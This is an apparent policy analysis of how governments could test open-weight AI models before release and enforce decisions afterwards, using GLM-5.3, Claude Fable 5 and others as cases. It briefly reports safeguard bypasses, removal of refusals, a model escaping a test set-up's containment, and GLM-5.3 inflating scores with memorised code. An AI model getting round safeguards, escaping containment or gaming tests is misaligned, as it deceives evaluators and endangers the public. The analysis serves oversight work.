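Before testing for anything dangerous, the testers should reproduce a few scores the developer has already reported. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, repeating Z.ai's results on a science test and a mathematics test to rule out configuration errors. The first Japanese run of GLM-5.3 had a fault in the software that lets a model act over many steps, which question-and-answer tests like these might not have exposed. At least one of the reproduced scores should therefore come from a test that uses such software.

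The testers next run the screening test, then a full capability evaluation in any field where the score is high, and finally the tampering evaluation. They send their draft findings to the developer, which gets a few days to point out errors. An official who did not run the tests then decides and gives written reasons.

### Three possible testers

| | Developer | Accredited private evaluator | Government body |
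|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best, but may know little about weapons | Strong in its own field, such as hacking or biology | Broad, if it can recruit |
| Classified threat information | Usually none | Only with security clearances | Yes |
| Independence | Has a stake in the release | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Independent of the developer, but exposed to politics |
| Capacity | Grows with the company | Few firms do this work | Limited by its budget |
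| Cost | Falls on the developer | Falls on whoever hires it | Falls on taxpayers unless the body charges a fee |

Developers can report their results honestly. Outsiders repeated Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3 and confirmed its figures. But developers also choose what to report, and CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities or safeguards.

A specialist firm may notice what a general tester misses. One such firm, Irregular, inserted flaws into open-source code, gave the code to GLM-5.3 and then read through the model's successful runs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the recalled code only supported a finding the model had already made, but a tester who just counted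 correct answers would still have overestimated how well the model finds flaws in unfamiliar code.

Only a government body can easily compare a model's abilities with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers, but the American one, CAISI, has little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times that $15 million and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget. The two comparisons imply that UK AISI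 has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

Fifteen tampering evaluations at the $1 million level would use up CAISI's budget for the year. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a statutory basis and $20 million a year, told a House hearing that CAISI would probably need closer to $100 million. At the same hearing, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies. The difference in resources between CAISI and UK AISI may already affect results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, although the developers may also have given the two bodies different access.

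CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. In November, Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring it more money and influence.

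Associated Press also says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Transformer dates the halt to June. The halt seems to have been partial, because CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models between July and September. A body that publishes assessments of foreign models but not domestic ones would have trouble defending its decisions as impartial.

The most workable arrangement divides the review among three parties. The developer runs the full set of tests and hands over the records, an accredited evaluator repeats the tests on which the decision depends, and the government body adds any classified tests and makes the decision. The body's head should have a fixed term, and the statute should require the body to publish its findings on every model by a set date.

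### Evaluators paid by the developer

A private evaluator that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them, a problem familiar from other industries. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

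An AI authority could copy most of this. Developers would pay a fee into a common fund, and the authority would choose an evaluator at random from an accredited list, pay it a fixed amount and repeat some of its tests. Accreditation should exclude firms that sell other services to the developer. The method works less well with few evaluators, because a random choice among three firms is easy to predict. Evaluators shouldn't have to accept the kind of terms OpenAI set for METR.

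The fee could rise with the developer's revenue. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, so a $1 million evaluation would cost it about 1% of that. A university would need public funding.

A competitor should not be the official tester, however skilled it is, because a company should not decide whether its rival may release a product. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 was useful, though, and an authority could accept such results as evidence and check them.

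Large developers now support some form of outside testing. On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, and for mandatory checks of a model's alignment before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI also backed four California bills on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors, and the governor signed two of them. Stanciuc cautions that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Drafters should therefore check who would qualify as an evaluator under any text the industry supplies.

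### Why an interface is not enough

A developer could offer the testers an API instead of the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue against this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, so the tester can fine-tune the model, calculate which inputs are most likely to defeat its safeguards, and look for abilities it doesn't show in its answers. They also describe outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, documentation and results of internal tests, and helps the tester decide where to look.

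A black-box tester who finds no dangerous behaviour may have failed to find the right prompt. This is particularly serious for open weights, because attackers will have white-box access. Tse and colleagues cite this problem and conclude that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and internal states.

The system behind an API can also differ from the one the developer will publish. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It warned that tests through the API could give different results, especially for safeguards. CAISI could download the weights only because they were already public. A law would have to give it the same access before release.

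### Protecting the weights during the review

If someone stole the weights from the testers, the decision about release would be pointless. The danger is greatest for models that fail, because the testers would then hold one of the few copies of a model too dangerous to publish.

Testers could work on the developer's machines, which avoids creating another copy of the model. But the developer could then watch the tests and train its next model on them, and a government can't run classified tests on a company's servers. A secure facility controlled by the authority solves both problems but costs more. Casper and colleagues recommend combining technical, physical and legal protections, such as controlled access, secure premises and enforceable confidentiality duties.

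Limiting the facility's outgoing traffic would make the weights harder to steal, because they are much larger than the test results, which are mostly text. GLM-5.3's weights take up 1,508 gigabytes, so at one megabit per second a thief would need about 140 days to send them out. The smallest compressed version, at 217 gigabytes, would still take 20 days, so the staff would have time to notice. Physical checks matter too, because a traffic limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk. After the review, the authority should delete its copies unless an appeal is pending.

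The same facility also has to contain the model, because a test of attack skills gives the model both the tools and the instructions to break into systems. The test set-up for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 failed to contain it.

A Chinese company might need its government's permission to give unpublished weights to an American agency, particularly under the export rules that China proposed in October. Both sides might accept testing at a facility in a third country, or by a Chinese laboratory whose results the authority recognised, but either would require a new agreement.

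### What fits into 14, 30 or 60 days

In 14 days, testers can measure what the unmodified model does. CAISI and UK AISI published their cyber results for Kimi K3 seven days after its launch, before its weights were due to be released. They managed this by running only a small number of automated tests. Two weeks leaves little time for experts to probe the model or for testers to discover that their first run was faulty.

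A wider set of tests fits into 30 days. CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the release. The assessment covered nine capability benchmarks, two of them in cyber, the model's safeguards, and its resistance to attackers who try to take control of it while it works. CAISI did not test a version with the trained-in safeguards removed. The remaining eight days would probably be enough to remove refusals by an inexpensive method, since outsiders published altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, but probably not to train new skills into the model and measure the gain.

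Sixty days would allow a tampering evaluation at several budgets, a repeat by another laboratory, and more runs if the result is close to the threshold. It would still be too short for a trial with novices in a biology laboratory, since the one by Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone.

Testers can save time by making each attempt shorter. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The model therefore solved about four-fifths as many tasks in one-third of the time. An authority could start with short runs in every field and extend them only where the results look dangerous.

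Sixty days is about half the average four-month lag between open and closed models. If the review delayed only open models, the lag would grow to about six months. Defenders would get two more months to prepare, but users of open models would fall two months further behind. For cyber capabilities, where UK AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, the same delay would lengthen the lag by 29% to 50%. If closed models had to wait just as long, the lag would stay the same.

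A 60-day review could be a heavy burden for a developer that releases models as quickly as Z.ai. A review starting on 16 June would have delayed GLM-5.2 until 15 August, the day after Z.ai announced the model's successor. A developer could start the review while still preparing the launch, but any significant change to the model after that would require new tests. A sensible compromise is 30 days for most models, with one 30-day extension if the screening test or an early result suggests danger.

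### If the reviewer misses the deadline

The law has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If the law allows the release, a dangerous model could become permanently available, and the public would suffer the harm. If it bars the release, the developer and its users may have to wait for no good reason.

Suppose the authority misses the deadline for 100 models, two of which are too dangerous to publish. Allowing release would make both dangerous models public, while barring it would delay 98 harmless ones. Allowing release is the better default only if the harm from one dangerous model is less than 49 times the harm from delaying one harmless model. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the harm would be far greater than that. For a coding model that scored low on every screening test, the chance of danger is much smaller than two in 100, so release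 is the better default.

The defaults also affect how people behave. If a model can be released when the authority misses its deadline, the developer benefits from delay, and a government can let a risky model through without taking responsibility for it. The American AI Security Act has this weakness because it generally lets a developer proceed if the government is late. If a missed deadline blocks release instead, the authority has less reason to finish its review, and a government that disliked open weights could block them by leaving the authority without staff. CAISI's present budget could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

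The default could instead depend on the screening test. A model that passed in every field could be released at the deadline. If the test flagged a model, its weights would stay private for up to 30 more days, though the developer could offer it as a hosted service with safeguards. After that, the authority would have to allow the release or persuade a court to extend the bar. The court might have to decide on incomplete evidence, but the authority could not delay indefinitely.

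### Five possible outcomes and three zones

A review can end in more ways than approval or refusal:

- Full release, which suits a model that stays below the threshold with enough margin after the testers have altered it.
- Staged release, in which vetted users get access first and the weights follow if later evidence supports it.
- Release with the hazardous capability removed, once the testers have tried and failed to restore it within the attacker's budget.
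- Hosted access only, for a model that is acceptable with monitoring and account bans but not without them.
- Refusal, for a model that would be too dangerous even as a service.

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai sorts models into three zones. In the *green* zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the released model and any maliciously modified versions. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and collect reports of problems afterwards.

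In the *yellow* zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take protective measures. The measures Tse and colleagues list are staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, downloads for approved users, and a hosted service while the developer evaluates a full release. A model is in the *red* zone if it has crossed a red line in a field such as biological threats or cyber offence. The developer then suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures by the wider ecosystem remain.

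The yellow zone is the hardest to turn into law. The framework says that many of the usual controls for this zone become obsolete once the weights are public. A model whose staged release ends with publication must therefore meet the green standard by that date, or the delay only postpones the risk. The framework cites Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staging and says the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Weeks later, Anthropic found that the published model's safeguards failed at least 64% of the time. A statute should therefore state what evidence is required before a model moves from one stage to the next.

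Letting approved users download the weights carries a similar risk, since one leak is enough to make them public. If 100 organisations receive the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Vetting users works much better when they use the model through a service than when each gets a copy.

A small laboratory that only publishes weights may not have the servers to host its model. A decision of "hosted access only" would then amount to refusal unless a cloud company agreed to run the model. The authority could keep a list of companies willing to do so under its conditions.

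A developer whose model is refused should be able to apply again once it has removed the dangerous ability or can show that defences have improved.

### Proof, appeal and publication

The law must say who bears the burden of proof, because many results will be inconclusive. Suppose the law prohibits publishing a model that succeeds at a certain attack more than 5% of the time, and a model succeeds in two of 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The developer can publish if the authority must prove that the model is above the threshold, but cannot publish yet if the developer must prove that it is below. After 400 runs with the same 2% success rate, the interval would shrink to between 0.9% and 3.9%, and the model would pass under either rule. At $46 a run, the 300 extra runs would cost $13,800.

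Neither the authority nor the developer should carry the burden of proof for the whole review. The developer should have to show that its tests were thorough, because it has the weights, the records and usually the most computing power. If the tests were not thorough, the authority can refuse to start the review period. Supporters of open weights can argue that the authority should carry the burden throughout, as US film censors must after *Freedman*. Supporters of strict control can point to medicines, which manufacturers must prove safe before selling.

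The rule could require less evidence for a short delay than for a refusal. Reasonable grounds for suspicion, such as a high screening score, would justify holding a model for 30 days. To refuse release, the authority should have to show that it is more likely than not that an attacker with the specified budget could bring the model above the threshold. This standard would let some dangerous models through when the evidence is weak. The authority could reduce that risk, and treat every developer alike, by setting a wide margin in advance instead of using its discretion in each case.

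Recent American decisions had little of this structure. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that on 12 June the government used its export-control powers to suspend access to Anthropic's strongest models, even for the company's own non-citizen employees. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. OpenAI delayed a wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and then asked for a clearer approval process, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A statute should require the deciding official to rely on the test report and to explain any departure from it.

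A developer that disputes the findings needs a quick way to appeal. An independent panel could order another laboratory to repeat the contested tests within 14 days, and a court could then review whether the authority followed the law. The weights must stay private during the appeal, because publishing them would make its outcome irrelevant. If part of the evidence is secret, a lawyer with a security clearance could challenge it on the developer's behalf.

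An approval is harder to challenge, because an appeal can achieve nothing once the weights are published. The authority could announce its decision five days before release to give a power grid operator, for example, time to submit new evidence or at least prepare.

The public report should name the outcome, the threshold, the assumed attacker, the tests, the scores with their margins of error and the reasons for the decision. The authority should withhold working attacks, the exact method of altering the model, unrepaired flaws and the content of classified tests. It should also keep some ordinary test tasks secret, because Irregular's results show how far memorised code can distort a score. But it should disclose mistakes in the testing method. Other testers can use the Japanese institute's account of its faulty first run, for example, to avoid the same mistake.

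The rule needs a separate deadline for publishing the assessment. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after the date on the document.

### A 30-day review of GLM-5.3

If Z.ai had handed over GLM-5.3's weights when it announced the model on 14 August, a 30-day review starting that day would have ended on 13 September. That is 16 days after the weights actually appeared and four days before CAISI published its report.

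A tester working at CAISI's pace could have met this deadline. CAISI's report came 20 days after it could download the weights. A 20-day review starting on 14 August would have ended on 3 September, leaving ten days for a tampering evaluation and the developer's reply. Anthropic took 32 days, which would have been two days late. The Japanese institute took nine weeks, which would have run until 16 October, too late even for a 60-day limit.

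By 28 August, the authority could have repeated Z.ai's browser-attack test and corrected a faulty set-up if its staff had read the logs promptly. By 13 September, it could also have measured how often simple techniques defeated the safeguards, made a copy of the model that didn't refuse requests, and let specialists work with the model. It probably could not have found out how much more dangerous $1 million of further training would make the model, or whether the model would help a novice in a biology laboratory.

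The table assumes that the authority got the same results as Z.ai, CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular. The thresholds are examples, except for the harm figures, which resemble those in American bills. Claude Mythos 5, the closed model in the comparisons, is Claude Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed. CNA reports that Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

| Threshold | Result for GLM-5.3 | Decision on 13 September |
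|---|---|---|
| Completes any simulated multi-stage attack | Completed three of 13 at least once | No public weights |
| Builds a complete attack in more than 10% of attempts at known browser flaws | 12%, with a margin of error of at least three points | Extension for a larger test |
| Scores higher than the best open model at building browser attacks | 54%, against 32% for Kimi K3 | No public weights |
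| Scores higher than the best closed models at finding flaws | 84.5%, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 | No public weights |
| Scores higher than the best closed models at building browser attacks | 54%, against 78% for Claude Mythos 5 | Full release |
| Creates an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No test can establish this | Full release, if the authority has the burden of proof |

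The same model passes or fails depending on the threshold, even though nobody disputes the main measurements. The two comparisons with closed models have opposite results because GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The 0.7-point gap in finding flaws is small enough that it could be due to chance, so under a rule with a margin of error it would have counted as a tie.

The 10% threshold shows why the law must specify in advance how to treat uncertainty. An official who went by the average would have refused release, while one who required proof that the model was above the threshold would have allowed it. More attempts at the same 41 flaws would have reduced the uncertainty only a little, so the authority would have needed new flaws, and 30 more days might not have been enough to prepare them.

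Under the three-zone framework, GLM-5.3 would probably have been at least yellow. Its safeguards were easy to remove, so the remaining risk depended almost entirely on its capabilities. Z.ai could have kept the weights private and continued the hosted service under its programme for selected security partners, which Axios described at the launch.

The review alone would have given software projects 16 more days to repair the flaws Z.ai had found, which would have made little difference. Z.ai had not yet disclosed most of those flaws at the announcement. If the authority had delayed publication until the usual 90 days for repairs had passed, counted from the announcement, the weights would have come out around 12 November. Defenders who wanted to run the model on their own machines would have waited 11 weeks longer, and projects that Z.ai notified late would still have had less than 90 days.

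This evidence best supported postponing the release of the weights while the authority tested altered copies and projects repaired the flaws. A full refusal would have been harder to justify. GLM-5.3 could build real attacks, but it failed most of the time, and the demonstrations closest to real use relied on specialists.

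## Enforcement once the weights are public

A government can have a closed model switched off after release, as the United States did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but nobody can switch off a model whose weights have been published. A law can still put pressure on the developer, the companies that distribute or run the model, and buyers and users, but each of these measures affects only some of the copies.

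### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

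The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Anthropic, the company under suspension, replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Other laboratories could check this claim by running the same prompts.

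Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. The department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

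The government had stopped all authorised use with a single letter to Anthropic. Anthropic could change the safeguards on its own servers, and every customer got the change at once. The government could also reverse the order if it was a mistake.

The order's legal basis was much weaker than its practical effect. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the decision but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

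Lawfare notes that within days of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any company in any country could download and run. The Commerce Department could not have shut that model off by sending a letter.

### What a fine can deter

The developer is usually the easiest party to identify after a release. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $284 million, about 2.7 times what Z.ai earned in 2025, 3% is about $8.5 million. The maximum fine would therefore be the fixed €15 million, or about $17 million at an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. The percentage matters only for companies with more than €500 million in turnover.

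A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if:

*p* × *F* > *B*

*F* is the size of the fine, *p* is the chance that the authority imposes and collects it, and *B* is what the developer gains by breaking the rule. If *p* is 50%, the expected fine is about $8.6 million, or 11 days of this developer's revenue.

*B* depends on which part of the rule the developer breaks. Suppose that publishing the weights would add $14 million to its profit over the following year. A developer that skips a 30-day review its model would have passed gains about one month of that profit, or $1.2 million, so the expected fine is large enough to deter it. A developer that publishes after a refusal gains the whole $14 million, and the expected fine is too small. The gain could be much larger if the release impresses investors. For a company worth $10 billion, a 1% rise in value is $100 million, almost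 six times the maximum fine. These figures are invented, but they show why a cap high enough to deter developers from skipping a review may be too low when they have more to gain.

The FRONTIER Act's maximum daily penalty of $1 million per violation would reach $60 million after 60 days. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot end the violation by withdrawing the weights, so the law has to define when the penalty stops growing. It could stop when the developer hands over the weights, the test records and everything it knows about the danger, which would give the developer a reason to cooperate after release.

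An authority may have more leverage over the developer's other business. Open-weight companies often earn money by running their models for customers, and Z.ai sells access through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The authority could suspend that paid service in its territory, or refuse to approve the company's next model until it complies. At Z.ai's pace of releases, a six-month ban could block three generations of its models. Refusing approval is a weaker threat against a laboratory that plans only one release. A company could also publish through a new affiliate, so the ban would have to cover businesses under the same control.

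Making developers liable to victims adds less to enforcement. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is accountable. A law could presume that a developer was negligent if it skipped a required test, but the victim would still have to show which model the attacker used. According to Just Security, an attacker who only sends prompts to a public model leaves little evidence that investigators can find independently. If the attacker runs the weights privately, there isn't even a provider's log to check.

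### Hosting platforms

Most people get open weights from a few well-known sites, so a removal order makes a model much harder to find. The order has to take effect quickly, because at GLM-5.3's later rate of about 13,700 downloads a day, a site that took three days to remove a model would already have supplied about 41,000 downloads. Anyone who has a copy can still upload it elsewhere or share it directly.

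Hugging Face has removed models before. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how its staff took down a model fine-tuned to sing in the voice of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, citing a ban on political uses in the licence of one of the model's components. The case shows that a platform can act on a derivative. But Hugging Face had listed only ten takedown requests from governments and companies by November 2023, which gives little evidence of how it would cope with thousands.

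A release certificate would let platforms block unapproved releases before the first download. The authority would publish the hash of every file it had approved, and a platform would accept the weights of a model covered by the law only if the hash matched. The platform would also keep a list of prohibited files and check re-uploads against it.

Hashes catch only exact copies. To find altered or compressed copies, the platform would have to compare their weights with those of prohibited models. Light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their old values, so a comparison can often identify the original model, but an uploader can defeat it by encrypting the file or changing the weights enough. False alarms are also a problem. UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face* cites Nvidia's figure of at least 3 million models on the platform. A check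 that wrongly flagged one model in a thousand would hold up at least 3,000, and their owners would need a quick way to appeal.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which the companies announced in September 2026, would give the leading maker of AI chips control of this checkpoint. Nvidia expects to complete the $12.93 billion deal in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such an inquiry doesn't imply wrongdoing, and Nvidia says the platform will keep working with other chip, cloud and AI companies.

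The purchase has advantages for enforcement. Nvidia has the money to check uploads properly and too much business in America and Europe to ignore an order. But it earns more when more people run their own models, so it has a reason to interpret a removal duty narrowly. It could also favour models that run best on its own chips, and users who stopped trusting the platform would move to sites that regulators find harder to reach. A law should therefore place the same duties on every platform above a certain size, let outsiders audit removals, and keep the official list of certificates with the authority. Other platforms could then keep checking uploads if Hugging Face changed its policies or lost users.

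### Cloud services, government buyers and users

The largest open models need hardware that few people own, so many customers pay someone else to run them. According to National Law Review, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled roughly 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, in mid-2026. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can monitor requests and ban accounts just as the developer of a closed model can. The law could require companies to do this for any model the authority has found dangerous, or prohibit them from offering the model at all.

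This would control ordinary commercial use but do much less about a customer who rents bare machines and loads the weights privately. The cloud company sees the rental and perhaps the network traffic, but it doesn't normally inspect what its customers run. It could verify the identity of anyone who rents eight or more data-centre chips, about the minimum for Kimi K3. But hospitals and universities would have to pass the same check, and criminals could get around it with a false identity, a foreign provider or hijacked machines. The check also wouldn't cover people who use the compressed version of GLM-5.3 that fits on a €10,000 computer, because they don't need a cloud company.

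Governments can also refuse to buy products that contain an untested model. The China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. A milder bill that was advancing in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

A purchasing ban reduces the government's own exposure and costs sellers some revenue, but it puts little pressure on a developer that gives its model away and has no effect on attackers. Officials may also not know which model a product is built on. In *Output derivatives clause*, a discussion of licences at the Open Source Initiative, one participant cites the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's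 Qwen family forms the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. A purchasing rule would therefore have to require suppliers to declare which models a product derives from.

If the aim is safety, the rule should require a test certificate rather than exclude models by country of origin. A ban on Chinese models would exclude a harmless Chinese model but allow a dangerous American one. Purchasing powers are also easy to misuse. In February 2026, the president directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and a court suspended parts of the action a month later.

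Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever software the intruder uses, so a testing law need not create a new offence for people who do it with an open-weight model. Licences add little to the criminal law. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4% of the 500 leading open models have permissive licences, which do not restrict what people use the model for. About 21% have a use policy, either in the licence or alongside it. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers that tried to enforce such policies would often face substantial legal barriers, although businesses will probably comply to avoid legal risk. Someone planning a serious crime has much less reason to worry about a breach of contract.

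### Who answers for an altered copy

A derivative model may be a compressed copy, a version trained on legal documents, or a version altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The EU's guidelines put almost no duties on people who make the third kind. Making the original developer responsible for every derivative would overcorrect, since the developer can't know what changes strangers will make.

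A tampering evaluation makes it easier to divide responsibility between developers and people who modify their models. If a model passed after testers had removed its refusals and trained it further, the approval can cover anyone who publishes a similar alteration. Most people who fine-tune models would then have nothing to file. Someone who adds a dangerous ability beyond what the testers tried should need a new approval. If the authority approved a model only because the developer had removed an ability, anyone who restores that ability and publishes the result should face the same penalties as a developer that releases a model after being denied approval.

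Some licences try to pass duties on to downstream users by contract. One clause, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the original use restrictions in their own licence. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,142,823 model pages that were on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found that, in practice, these restrictions soon disappear from view.

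They reconstructed about a million links between models and their derivatives. They then picked out 1,916 original models with visible use restrictions, such as a ban on military use, and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. A model fine-tuned from the original is one step away, and a compressed copy of that model is two. The share that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. After *h* steps, it is roughly:

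share still showing a restriction ≈ (½)^(*h* ÷ 1.31)

The curve gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also found that the public record was complete enough to tell whether a restriction applied for only 38% of models one step from the original, and for 9% at seven steps. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because it is the first distance at which the share falls below 20%. Restrictions may still be legally binding beyond that point, but an inspector usually cannot establish this from the public record.

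Software packages lose their licence terms differently from models. In PyPI, a large library of Python packages used for comparison, licence restrictions weakened over the first two steps and then levelled off. A package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's abilities with no built-in record of their source.

A testing law would have the same problem if it relied on people to copy a certificate from one model page to the next. Xu and colleagues simulated several rules that a platform could impose. One rule copied the parent's restrictions to every derivative with a missing licence. It made no difference to the horizon unless the platform enforced it in more than half of cases, largely because many family trees had no clear licence to copy. Another rule required a declaration for every derivative with a missing licence, and treated the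 model as restricted if no ancestor had a clear licence. This raised the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%, though the 75% figure varied widely between simulations. A platform that checks certificates should likewise treat a large model of unknown origin as unapproved.

Models that have been altered two or more times matter less than their number suggests, because they account for only 7% of model downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A copy with its refusals removed is often just one alteration away from the original, so a platform should concentrate its checks on models altered once. The record for these models is already poor, so the platform cannot rely on what uploaders declare.

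Distillation is harder to trace, because the new model is trained on its teacher's answers and contains none of its weights. In *Output derivatives clause*, the licence researcher Duan (2025) withdrew a proposed licence that would have covered distilled models, partly because nobody can reliably verify that distillation took place. A law that depended on proving a distilled model's ancestry would therefore often fail, but the authority can test what the model does without knowing where it came from.

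### Developers abroad and the limits of export controls

A fine has little effect on a developer with no staff, assets or customers in the country that imposes it. Governments have therefore looked to export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

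Published weights are a poor place to enforce a rule. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it excluded models whose weights are public, as an expert explained on a Lawfare podcast. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes this as a broad exclusion that leaves most open-source AI outside the controls. A company could therefore publish its weights worldwide without the licence it might need to send them to a single customer abroad.

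Lawmakers could end the exclusion for models that have not passed a required test. The control would then apply before publication, to developers the government can already reach, but it would raise the same free-speech questions as a licence. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. Applying the control after publication would achieve very little. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and could reduce both innovation and American influence.

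Controlling computer chips is a more promising way to enforce a rule. The 2025 rule also claimed authority over closed weights trained anywhere in the world in facilities built around American AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to National Law Review. A separate rule from January 2026 allows case-by-case sales of some advanced chips to China on nine conditions. One requires cloud companies to promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. A future licence could similarly require buyers to have their models tested before publishing them. But that condition would be hard to check, and it would become less effective as Chinese companies switched to domestic chips.

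China may soon have more control over its own developers than any foreign government does. Its draft export controls of October 2026 include 23 AI technologies. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), they would cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models among the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The Straits Times describes a narrower rule that would cover such models only if developers trained them on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3 is well below it but might be covered because of its ranking.

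China's draft export controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to the commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. They would therefore not recall anything already released. New exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences and could proceed once the company had registered them. The state would learn about such a release in advance without necessarily testing the model or delaying it, but it could later make the licences harder to get.

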